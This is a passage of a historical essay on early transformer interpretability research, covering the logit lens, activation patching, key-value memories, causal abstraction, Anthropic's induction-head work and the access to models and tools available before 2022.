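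The team patched neurons in 2,873 sentences about professions. To study attention heads, they patched the attention weights in sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. The first six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5. A model with random weights showed no such pattern, so training must have produced it.

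They also looked at the three most influential heads. One attended to the person the stereotype suggested, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person. The effects of individual heads added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect, which suggested that the heads worked mostly independently. This comes quite close to a circuit, and the team found it using a public model and a public software library. They located the components and measured each one's contribution, but did not work out from the weights how a head picks one person over the other.

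### The logit lens

Later the same year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, described a way to read GPT-2's unfinished predictions. The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into token scores, or logits, and applies it after every earlier layer:

scores after layer ℓ = Wᵀ · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm rescales it as the model does before its next layer, and W is the matrix that GPT-2 also uses to turn tokens into vectors. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the intermediate scores mostly made sense, although nothing in training requires them to. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle of the network, the model's final answer usually ranked near the top.

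The post came with a notebook that readers could run in a browser, so a lack of money was no obstacle to this kind of work. The author acknowledged that the lens shows the running prediction after each layer but not how the layer changed it.

In one example from the post, the author gave GPT-2 a short text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the answer appeared only in the very last layers. The author had expected such an obvious repetition to show up sooner, and wrote in the comments, "I have no idea how it does it". An induction head would make this prediction and is probably the explanation, though nobody checked this example. The author had the right model and a working tool, and was writing about the puzzle in public more than a year before Anthropic published its work on induction heads.

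*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, possibly because different layers represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens builds directly on the logit lens by learning a correction for each layer.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took on the MLP layers, which NLP researchers usually call feed-forward layers. They pointed out that such a layer works much like a lookup table. Leaving out constants:

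MLP(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key kᵢ (its incoming weights) and a value vᵢ (its outgoing weights). The better the input x matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream.

To see what the keys match, the team used a public 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and collected the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

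The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each one into scores over the vocabulary, which is the logit lens applied to a single neuron's weights, and checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. It almost never did in the first ten layers. The match rate reached 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. In at least 68 percent of cases, a layer's combined prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons.

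Looking only at the strongest activations probably makes neurons seem simpler than they are, as the work on curve detectors had shown. Some of the neurons with several patterns may have been polysemantic, although the patterns could overlap, as with one neuron that responded both to the word "press" and to news coverage. Even so, the work partly explained the same layers with which Elhage and colleagues reported much less success a year later. It has also held up well. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with the features that sparse autoencoders find. If that paper's conclusion is right, researchers could have gone much further with ordinary neurons in 2021 than most tried to.

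### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues set out what it would mean for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at L with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L really holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, for every pair of inputs a and a′:

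algorithm(a, with its partial sum from a′) = network(a, with L from a′)

The swap is the same operation as activation patching, but the paper adds an exact prediction of the result, so the hypothesis can fail. The paper also clearly addresses the weakness of probes. A probe might read z from L, but if the equation holds, the network doesn't use L to store z.

The team applied this to a hard logic test in which a model must work out, for example, that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A version of BERT got 88 percent right, against 46 percent for an older recurrent model. The swaps showed that BERT, unlike the recurrent model, partly followed a tree-shaped procedure from formal logic, which combines the relations between matching words into relations between phrases.

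This meets part of the standard Olah's group had set for vision, since the researchers could predict what an intervention would do. But somebody has to propose the algorithm in advance, and the method does not explain how the weights carry it out. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) later relaxed a different restriction by allowing one variable of the algorithm to be spread across many neurons.

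*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), from Geiger's group, contains rare direct evidence that computing power was short. The researchers had 36 candidate locations in BERT but, "due to computational constraints", ran a random sample of swaps and then concentrated on the most promising location. More money would have paid for a wider search, but they evidently didn't need it to invent the method.

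### A missing question or missing contact

The works on mediation, the logit lens, key-value memories and causal abstraction have 18 named authors in total, about twice as many as the Circuits thread. So although the field was large, only a small part of it got close to mechanisms, which makes the literature a weaker test of staffing than 150 studies would suggest. It is a good test of model access, and it is hard to see how access to larger models would have changed any of these results.

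Researchers may have missed circuits in this period because they weren't asking the right question. They asked whether BERT encoded grammar, which words mattered, or which heads carried a bias, but did not try to trace a computation through the weights from the input tokens to the prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the later work on induction heads as a step beyond this literature because it interpreted how pairs of heads interact, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

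Some academic researchers were already trying to explain how transformers work. Geva and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand the mechanism of transformers and not individual predictions, and Geiger and colleagues were plainly looking for algorithms. Researchers probably lacked the more specific idea of explaining a model completely from its weights, and of choosing a model simple enough to make that possible. Rogers and colleagues complained that the size of transformers limited experiments with training them and removing parts. Training a much smaller transformer avoids that problem, and a university could have afforded it. But a two-layer model is bad at the tasks on which NLP researchers compared their systems, so few of them had a reason to want one.

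The other explanation is that the necessary methods existed but people in different communities did not read each other's work. A commenter on the logit lens post noted that a paper on BERT had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier. Geva and colleagues then used the same conversion without citing the post or the paper. They did not cite the Circuits thread either, although the Clarity team had also started by collecting the inputs that most activate a neuron. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, to BERT in 2021. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper from that year instead of the two from 2020.

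Saphra and Wiegreffe blame this partly on where people published. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic researchers shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all in case it helped make AI more dangerous. NLP researchers often didn't know this work existed, and later complained that newcomers were reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers in the attention dispute, so this is one side's history. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the other side's reply that focusing on detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. The newcomers could have reinvented existing tools and still put them to better use.

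The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are from 2023 and 2024, and Olah's group was still working on vision until the end of 2020. Before then, there was hardly any mechanistic community working on language that NLP researchers could have ignored. The later separation wasn't complete either, since Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) cites both Clark and Voita. Poor contact certainly caused duplicated work after 2021, but it can explain the delay before 2021 only if vision and NLP researchers would have learned something decisive from each other.

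By the autumn of 2020, someone who had read *Zoom In*, the mediation paper and the logit lens post had a reason to look for circuits, a way to test them, and an unexplained case of copying in a public model. That reader could perhaps have found induction heads in GPT-2 up to a year before Anthropic published them. This is a guess, and it assumes the reader already wanted an explanation at the level of weights. The lack of interest in such explanations therefore seems to have mattered more than the lack of contact with the Clarity team. A few fellowships placing NLP researchers with that team in 2019 might have supplied both the interest and the contact at little cost. A larger budget for existing research would mostly have paid for more probes.

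## The 2021 mathematical framework for transformers

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic began by training language models too small to be useful, with zero, one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. Most of the small models had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position. They were simple enough for a person to write nearly everything each model computes in one equation.

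The team left biases and layer normalization out of the equation to keep it short. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its sums, and omitting them makes little difference because a slightly larger model without biases can do the same thing. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Most of that operation is fixed and can go into the neighboring weights, but the scaling factor changes with the input, which makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different layers.

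### The residual stream as a sum

The residual stream does no processing of its own. At any position in a two-layer model, its final value is:

x_final = x₀ + Σ (outputs of layer-one heads) + Σ (outputs of layer-two heads)

Here x₀ is the embedding, the vector the model first converts the token into. A matrix W_U, the unembedding, turns x_final into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results, so researchers can calculate each head's contribution to the score for "Obama" separately.

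Residual connections made it possible to break attention-only transformers into parts, because these models apply no non-linear function to the residual stream itself. One commenter on *Zoom In* had thought that such connections would make networks hard to break into parts. Attention-only transformers are unusual even among networks with residual connections, since ResNets apply a non-linear function to their stream.

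The team could also calculate "virtual weights" between layers that are far apart. If an early layer writes to the stream with one matrix and a later layer reads from it with another, the product of the two matrices describes how the later layer responds to the earlier one.

The residual stream is hard to interpret directly because so many neurons share it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, for each of the stream's dimensions, about 100 neurons have written to it and about 100 more will read from it. The logit lens had read the stream after each layer, but Elhage and colleagues instead multiplied out the weights to see what each component had added.

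Heads in the same layer are easy to separate too. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer stacks the results r of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into a block for each head gives an ordinary sum:

W_O [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

The two versions give the same result. Programmers prefer the stacked version because it runs faster, but the other makes it obvious that the heads in a layer work independently.

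### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head uses four matrices to move information from a source position j to a destination position i. W_Q turns the stream at the destination into a query, W_Q xᵢ, and W_K turns the stream at the source into a key, W_K xⱼ. The better the query and key match, the more the head attends to that source. W_V determines what the head reads from the source, W_V xⱼ, and W_O determines how it writes this to the destination.

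The four matrices only ever act in pairs, so the framework replaces them with two products:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

A softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern A, whose entries for each destination sum to one. The first product, which the team called the query-key (QK) circuit, determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from there and how this affects the prediction.

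Running a real model with these products would be very slow, which may be one reason few people had written attention this way. But the split allows a useful thought experiment in which someone runs the model once, saves every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so matrix multiplication describes the whole computation.

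### Multiplying out a one-layer model

A model with no layers only embeds the current token and unembeds it to score each possible next token. The scores are W_U W_E t, where t is a list with a 1 in the place of the current token and zeros everywhere else, W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. At best, the scores match a bigram table, which records how often each token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

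Adding one layer of heads changes the stream at position i to:

xᵢ = W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ A^h(i, j) W_OV^h W_E tⱼ

The first part is the embedding, and the second is what each head h has copied from each source position. Multiplying by W_U gives the scores:

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ A^h(i, j) (W_U W_OV^h W_E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

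The symbol ⊗ combines an operation across positions (on its left) with an operation on the vector at each position (on its right). Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions. The step is the same as multiplying out brackets in algebra, where c(1 + a)b becomes cb + cab. The team called it path expansion because each term describes one path from an input token to the output scores.

The first term is the bigram table again. In the second, W_U W_OV^h W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entries give the effect on every possible next token of attending to a given source token. The attention pattern comes from another table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, which gives the score for every pair of destination and source tokens. (Position also affects attention, and the equations leave this out.)

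Together, the two tables give what the team called skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token, a gap of any length, the current token and a predicted next token. One example from a real model was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset". Another common type helps predict words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. The model has one token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but it needs two, "R" and "alph", without the space. Some heads therefore attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the score for "alph".

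The tables also explain a strange kind of mistake. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", so that it can help to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What it copies depends only on the source, "keep", so it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head can only compute a product f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), where a is the source, b is the current token and c is the prediction, and neither factor links b to c. The team often saw such errors in the weights but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

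With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a model in this form to understanding a huge linear regression, where no step is mysterious but nobody can keep all the numbers in mind.

The team wanted a single number to measure whether a head copies. If M is a head's OV table, an eigenvector v is a combination of tokens for which Mv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. A positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the scores of the same tokens, which is roughly what copying means. In a random matrix, about half of the eigenvalues would be negative. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were mainly copying. The measure is imperfect, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy, but its results matched what the team found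 by reading the tables' entries.

### Finding "Potter" with an induction head

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a stream that the first layer has already written to. A first-layer head can therefore influence a second-layer head's query, key or value, and the team called these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the model they studied most closely, nearly all the composition they detected was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads.

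Suppose a model reads "Harry Potter waved at Harry", with each word as one token, and has to predict the next word. A head in a one-layer model can compare the second "Harry" with each earlier token, but the best match is the first "Harry", and copying from there gives "Harry Harry". The useful token is the one after the match, "Potter", but its embedding doesn't indicate that "Harry" came before it.

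A previous-token head in layer one supplies this missing information by copying "Harry" into the stream at position two, which becomes:

x₂ = W_E t(Potter) + W_OV^prev W_E t(Harry)

The induction head in layer two computes its key from this whole sum. If its key matrix reads mainly the second part, the key at "Potter" is a description of "Harry". The team described this as shifting the key forward by one token. The important part of the score is then:

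score(5, j) ≈ t₅ᵀ M tⱼ₋₁, where M = W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E

M is again a table of tokens against tokens, but it compares the current token with the one before the source. If M gives high scores only to identical tokens, say 6 for a match and 0 otherwise, the result is:

| Position | Token | Token described by the shifted key | Score for "Harry" at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry | none | 0 |
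| 2 | Potter | Harry | 6 |
| 3 | waved | Potter | 0 |
| 4 | at | waved | 0 |
| 5 | Harry | at | 0 |

With these made-up scores, the softmax puts e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or about 99 percent, of the attention on "Potter". The head's OV circuit then copies "Potter", raising its score as the next token. If the current token has not occurred before, an induction head in the team's models attends to a special start token and adds very little.

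A one-layer model could also learn the skip-trigram "Potter … Harry" followed by "Potter", but only because the two names often occur together in its training text. The induction head works even for names that never occurred together in training, because M tests only whether two tokens are the same.

### Checks on the explanation and a correction

The theory predicted that induction heads would also work on repeated random tokens, and they did. But that test shows only that their behavior matches the theory.

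Elhage and colleagues returned to eigenvalues to check the mechanism. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV table should have mostly positive eigenvalues because the head copies, and so should M because the head matches identical tokens. When they plotted every head by both measures, all of the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. But strong composition could equally have come with negative eigenvalues, and they had not used the OV tables to choose the heads.

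They also tested whether they were right to ignore V-composition, in which one head copies what another has already copied. No single pair of heads seemed important, but the pairs might have mattered together. The team saved the attention patterns from a normal run, then reran the model with those patterns fixed, replacing the heads' outputs so that only paths through a limited number of heads remained. The longer paths made little difference to the model's predictions. Most of the heads' benefit came from second-layer heads acting individually, with attention patterns that depended on the first layer.

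After publication, the team found a bug in their measure of composition. The measure multiplies the matrices of two heads and takes the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To save time, their software changed the order of the matrices before taking the norm. AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, but their norms can differ. The mistaken version happened to respond strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads use and to filter out other kinds.

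Only one diagram was wrong. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is as important as in the original, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model was therefore less simple than first described, though the paper's account of the basic mechanism still held.

An outside replication gives a better idea of how complete that account was. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that his group had found induction heads in their own two-layer models and replaced the learned attention scores with idealized ones. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65 percent,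 and also matching on the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points. This left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution to performance unexplained in one of the simplest models that has such a head.

### The missing MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLP layers "a major weakness" of the work. Path expansion works only if every step is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron, so researchers can't expand the product through it. They have to understand the neurons one by one, as the Clarity team had done with InceptionV1.

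The team had some reason to expect this to work. The non-linear function should encourage each feature to line up with a single neuron, and a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But they could make little sense of most of the neurons, and they suspected superposition was the cause.

The 2021 methods left out MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Many attention heads in a normal transformer take input from MLP layers, so the methods couldn't fully explain those heads either. They therefore covered less than a third of a large model, and the team described the paper as a "foothold" for later work.

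### The case for induction heads in larger models

In March 2022, the same group published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, led by Catherine Olsson. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The team proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability in transformers of any size, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

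The team had defined induction heads by their weights, but that analysis was too difficult in models with MLP layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines them by their behavior. On a repeated string of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's score. This definition is easy to apply to any model, but a head can meet it without using the mechanism that the team had worked out in 2021.

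The study covered 34 models. Most were small, with one to six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the team compared each model's loss, which is its average prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss. A gain of 0.4 nats means giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same short period, when the training curve also had a bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not have this bump.

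After the bump, models were better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" there, because "Dursley" had followed the first two uses of "Mrs". Induction heads would cause both changes.

Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, so the team also changed the design of the models. They let each head mix the key of the current token with that of the token before it:

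new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s to a value between 0 and 1. A head with this "smeared" key can do induction without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the jump. The evidence is weaker for large models, which have many other ways to combine heads.

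The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The results were similar in small models with MLP layers, but harder to interpret because removing a head can also disrupt the neurons that use its output. The team did not run these tests on the full-scale models. They noted that the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model, roughly as N^1.33 for N parameters. By that rule, testing every head in the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as in the smallest full-scale model, which had 13 million parameters.

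More computing power would clearly have helped here, since testing every head at many stages of training takes a lot of it. But removing only the likely induction heads from the finished model would have taken far less, and would have tested the main claim where it was weakest.

For large models, the team relied mostly on timing, similarity to small models and examples. In the largest model, they found one induction head that helped translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads also copied random tokens, so they met the definition of induction heads. The examples make it plausible that the same heads do more than literal copying, but the team had hand-picked the examples and could not explain the behavior from the weights.

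The team rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium but only correlational for large models. They also described a good alternative explanation, that the bump could be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one result. Larger models have more heads and more room for other combinations, which together might matter more than induction heads. In 2024, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still described the induction head as a circuit element that "may be critical" for in-context learning, and noted that relatively little was known about how these heads emerge.

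### Staff and time

The 2021 paper has 25 authors, but Elhage and colleagues attribute the framework to about a year of conversations and experiments among Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and Olah. That year covers nearly all the time Olah had spent on transformers. Some of the year also went into the 2022 paper and software such as Garcon and PySvelte, so four person-years is a fairly generous estimate of the research time behind the framework.

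Most of Anthropic's technical staff also contributed to the systems that trained its models, but the company was building those systems for large models anyway. Elhage created the attention-only models himself.

By these figures, staff numbers were not much of an obstacle. Any large laboratory, and some universities, could have assigned four people to the problem in 2019. Who those people were may have mattered more. According to the contribution statements of the two papers, Olah developed the basic ideas of the framework, discovered induction heads and first noticed the bump in training. The others also contributed a great deal. Nanda, for example, improved the group's understanding of how heads combine, and Olsson described dozens of heads and neurons in detail. Although the contributions are impossible to separate, according to the statement, anyone who thinks four other people could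 have produced the paper earlier has to assume that one of them would have had Olah's insights.

### Mathematics and computing

The most striking example of already known mathematics in Elhage and colleagues' paper is the expansion into paths, which Dong and colleagues had derived while studying what kinds of function attention can express. Dong and colleagues' paper appeared in 2021, so it would not have helped anyone in 2019. But the derivation needs only the 2017 description of a transformer and some linear algebra, so a mathematically confident student could have done it in 2018 if somebody had suggested it.

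The team described their contribution as applying this kind of mathematics to interpretability, which was probably the hardest part. Dong and colleagues had the equation but used it to study a different question, while NLP researchers were describing attention heads one at a time. Nobody else seems to have multiplied the weights out into tables of tokens and read them.

The analysis needed comparatively little computing power. An attention head's tables are enormous, but they are products of much smaller matrices, so the team could find the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 table from a 64-by-64 matrix. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" notes that the right method could make a calculation that was painfully slow on a graphics card instant on an ordinary processor.

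Training the models was also inexpensive. The small models in the 2022 study each trained on about 10 billion tokens. By a rough calculation, a two-layer attention-only model would need a few days to do this on one data-center graphics card of the kind available in 2019.

### The role of large models

The contribution statement gives few details of how experiments on large models informed the framework, but the paper mentions some likely examples. The team had seen neurons and heads that appeared to delete information from the residual stream, which supported their view of the stream as a limited channel through which layers communicate. They had also found induction heads in large models, which must have made the two-layer result seem much more worth publishing. A group with only toy models might have found the same circuit and dismissed it as a curiosity.

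But public models could have given similar reassurance. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioral definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found probable induction heads in both, as he reported in a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In the largest GPT-2, one of these heads attended to the correct token almost everywhere in a repeated paragraph. This shows that the model was good enough, but not that the discovery was easy, because Lieberum knew exactly what to look for.

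Induction would have been harder to work out in GPT-2. That model adds positional information to the residual stream, and the Anthropic team saw signs that it also performs induction a second way. In this method, an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after that copy. A group trying to read GPT-2's weights in 2019 might have had to separate the two methods from each other and from the effects of the MLP layers. Training a two-layer model from scratch was the better approach, but few people had a reason to do it.

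### Whether a group could have written it in 2019

A capable group could probably have derived the equations, trained the models and found induction heads in 2019. The transformer design, the hardware and a large public model for comparison were all available by the end of that year, and others had already described previous-token heads. The large-model half of the 2022 study would have been harder to do then. It used a 13-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times the size of the largest GPT-2, and relied on copies saved throughout training. The public release of GPT-2 did not include such copies.

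It is less clear that a group in 2019 would have chosen this project. The natural way to extend the vision work was to study neurons, which in a transformer means studying the MLP layers. The Anthropic team concentrated on attention partly because they made much faster progress there. An earlier group might have spent a year on neurons before turning to attention, or might have given up.

Some earlier results hinted that small models were worth studying. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper had noted in-context learning in 2019, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones. These laws describe how loss falls as models grow. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) suggests that one-layer models' lack of induction heads could explain the exception. Five of the scaling paper's ten authors also co-wrote the 2021 framework,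 so some of the people who had seen the anomaly later worked with those who offered an explanation. One researcher could have compared a one-layer model with a two-layer model in 2020, but would also have needed to think that the answer was in the weights.

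## Access to models and software tools before 2022

A researcher who wanted to compare a one-layer model with a two-layer model in 2020 had to train both. Anyone content to study a finished language model could download one, and the choice had been growing since 2018:

| Date | Model | Parameters | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | BERT | 110 million (base version) | Weights |
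| February 2019 | GPT-2 small | 124 million | Weights |
| May 2019 | GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Weights |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 large | 774 million | Weights |
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Weights |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | A text interface |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Weights |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion | Weights |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Weights |
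| May 2022 | OPT | Up to 175 billion | Weights, with the largest version on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | 176 billion | Weights |

Google published BERT's code and weights together, as Devlin and Chang (2018) announced in *Open Sourcing BERT*. OpenAI was more cautious and released GPT-2 in stages, because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, this left time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next.

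OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* names four research organizations that worked with the full model before its public release. They studied whether readers believed its text, how extremists might use it, how to detect its output and how biased it was. None of the four projects, as OpenAI describes them, tried to work out the model's algorithms. This is only weak evidence about what researchers wanted, because OpenAI was looking for partners to study misuse. The same page mentions more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, and an 8.3-billion-parameter version that Nvidia had trained.

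OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through what it called a "text in, text out" interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the interface was starting as a private beta. OpenAI wanted the income, and it could cut off customers who misused the model, which would be impossible if they had the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, built GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX largely to give outsiders an open alternative.

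Researchers can study what a model does through a text interface, but hardly any of the methods described so far work through one. In the gender bias test by Vig and colleagues, for example, a researcher can measure the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" if the interface also returns the probabilities of likely next words. But measuring how much of that effect passes through one neuron requires overwriting the neuron's activation, which GPT-3 customers could neither see nor set.

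### Reading and overwriting activations

Software for this research has to read activations at any layer while the model is running, store them, and overwrite them before the next layer uses them. For small models, public software could do this in 2019. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, lets researchers attach a function called a hook, which runs when a layer finishes, receives the layer's output, and can return a replacement. Individual attention heads were harder to read and change, because standard code combines the heads of a layer in a single multiplication, so a researcher had to separate them first.

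Large models are much harder to work with. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. A top data-center graphics card in 2020 had about 40 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least nine cards, usually in more than one machine. A researcher's notebook runs on one machine, but the activation they want to study may be on another or divided among several cards. Saving the activations of all GPT-3's MLP neurons also requires a lot of storage, about 19 gigabytes for a single text of 2,048 tokens.

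*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's solution. Garcon runs the model on a server, with one process for each card. One process receives the researcher's request and passes it to the others, they all carry it out in step, and the server gathers the results. The researcher can also send a short function for the server to run wherever the activation is. For example, a function can find the ten pieces of text, out of millions, that most activate each neuron by keeping a running top ten next to each layer and discarding the rest. This is orders of magnitude faster than sending every activation back.

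Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but those lines relied on the systems Anthropic had already built for running large models. For the same reason, the company published a description of Garcon and not the tool itself. The other tools of the period did different jobs:

| Tool | Date | Purpose | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | 2018 | Feature visualization in vision models | Anyone |
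| BertViz | 2019 | Drawing attention weights in BERT, GPT-2 and similar models | Anyone |
| Garcon | Described in December 2021 | Reading, storing and overwriting activations in models of any size | Anthropic staff |
| PySvelte | December 2021 | Making interactive web diagrams from Python | Anyone |
| TransformerLens | 2022 | Reading, storing and overwriting activations in public transformers | Anyone |

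Lucid gave outsiders nearly everything the Clarity team had for studying vision models. For transformers, the public pre-2022 tools in this table only produce visualizations. BertViz shows where a head attends but cannot change anything in the model, and PySvelte needs another program to supply the numbers it displays.

Elhage and colleagues called Garcon "crucial" because it made their analysis of models possible. This is convincing for large models but less so for the two-layer models in their paper, which fit on one GPU and were explained mostly by multiplying weights together. Garcon still saved time with these small models, because a server could keep a model loaded for days. They also built an internal website on top of Garcon, where anyone on the team could edit a text and watch the activations change, and they say it greatly influenced their thinking. An outsider with hooks and a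 notebook could have run the same experiments but would have tried fewer of them.

Nanda helped to write the description of Garcon, then left Anthropic and created TransformerLens, which lets researchers work on public models in a similar way. The host of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him in a 2023 interview as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field. One person without a company's support could evidently write such a tool, and nothing in it required software newer than 2019. The field seems to have lacked somebody outside the large companies who knew from experience what the tool should do.

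### The argument for working with the largest models

In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah argued for the importance of access. He estimated that outsiders work one to three years behind the newest models, though the delay varied with their situation. Safety researchers who work at a company that trains large models, but separately from the people training them, might lose six months to a year. They would have to wait for a finished model, build special software for it and find colleagues who knew how to run it. Academic groups would be much further behind, because many had only a couple of graphics cards.

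The table of releases fits this estimate quite well. Outsiders could download a model of GPT-3's size about two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. But this lag delayed interpretability by two years only if researchers needed the newest models for their work.

Olah believed that access to large models mattered, because they behave in ways that small ones do not. Some of the largest gave wrong answers even though they had demonstrably learned the right ones, whereas small models could barely produce coherent text. Some abilities, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, appeared quite suddenly as models grew, and researchers cannot study the circuit for an ability in a model that lacks it. When he compared Anthropic with other laboratories, Olah supposed for the sake of argument, without any measurement, that safety research might be 20 times as effective on large models.

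His best example from interpretability was the work on multimodal neurons in CLIP, which he said would have been impossible without access to state-of-the-art models. He was right that the researchers needed a new type of model, since nobody had found such neurons in InceptionV1. But they used a version of CLIP that OpenAI was releasing anyway. Working inside OpenAI gave them a head start of perhaps a few months.

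In the contribution statement of the 2021 framework, the team credits access to models for all its interpretability research. But the team had access to everything, so its experience cannot show how far a group with only GPT-2 would have got.

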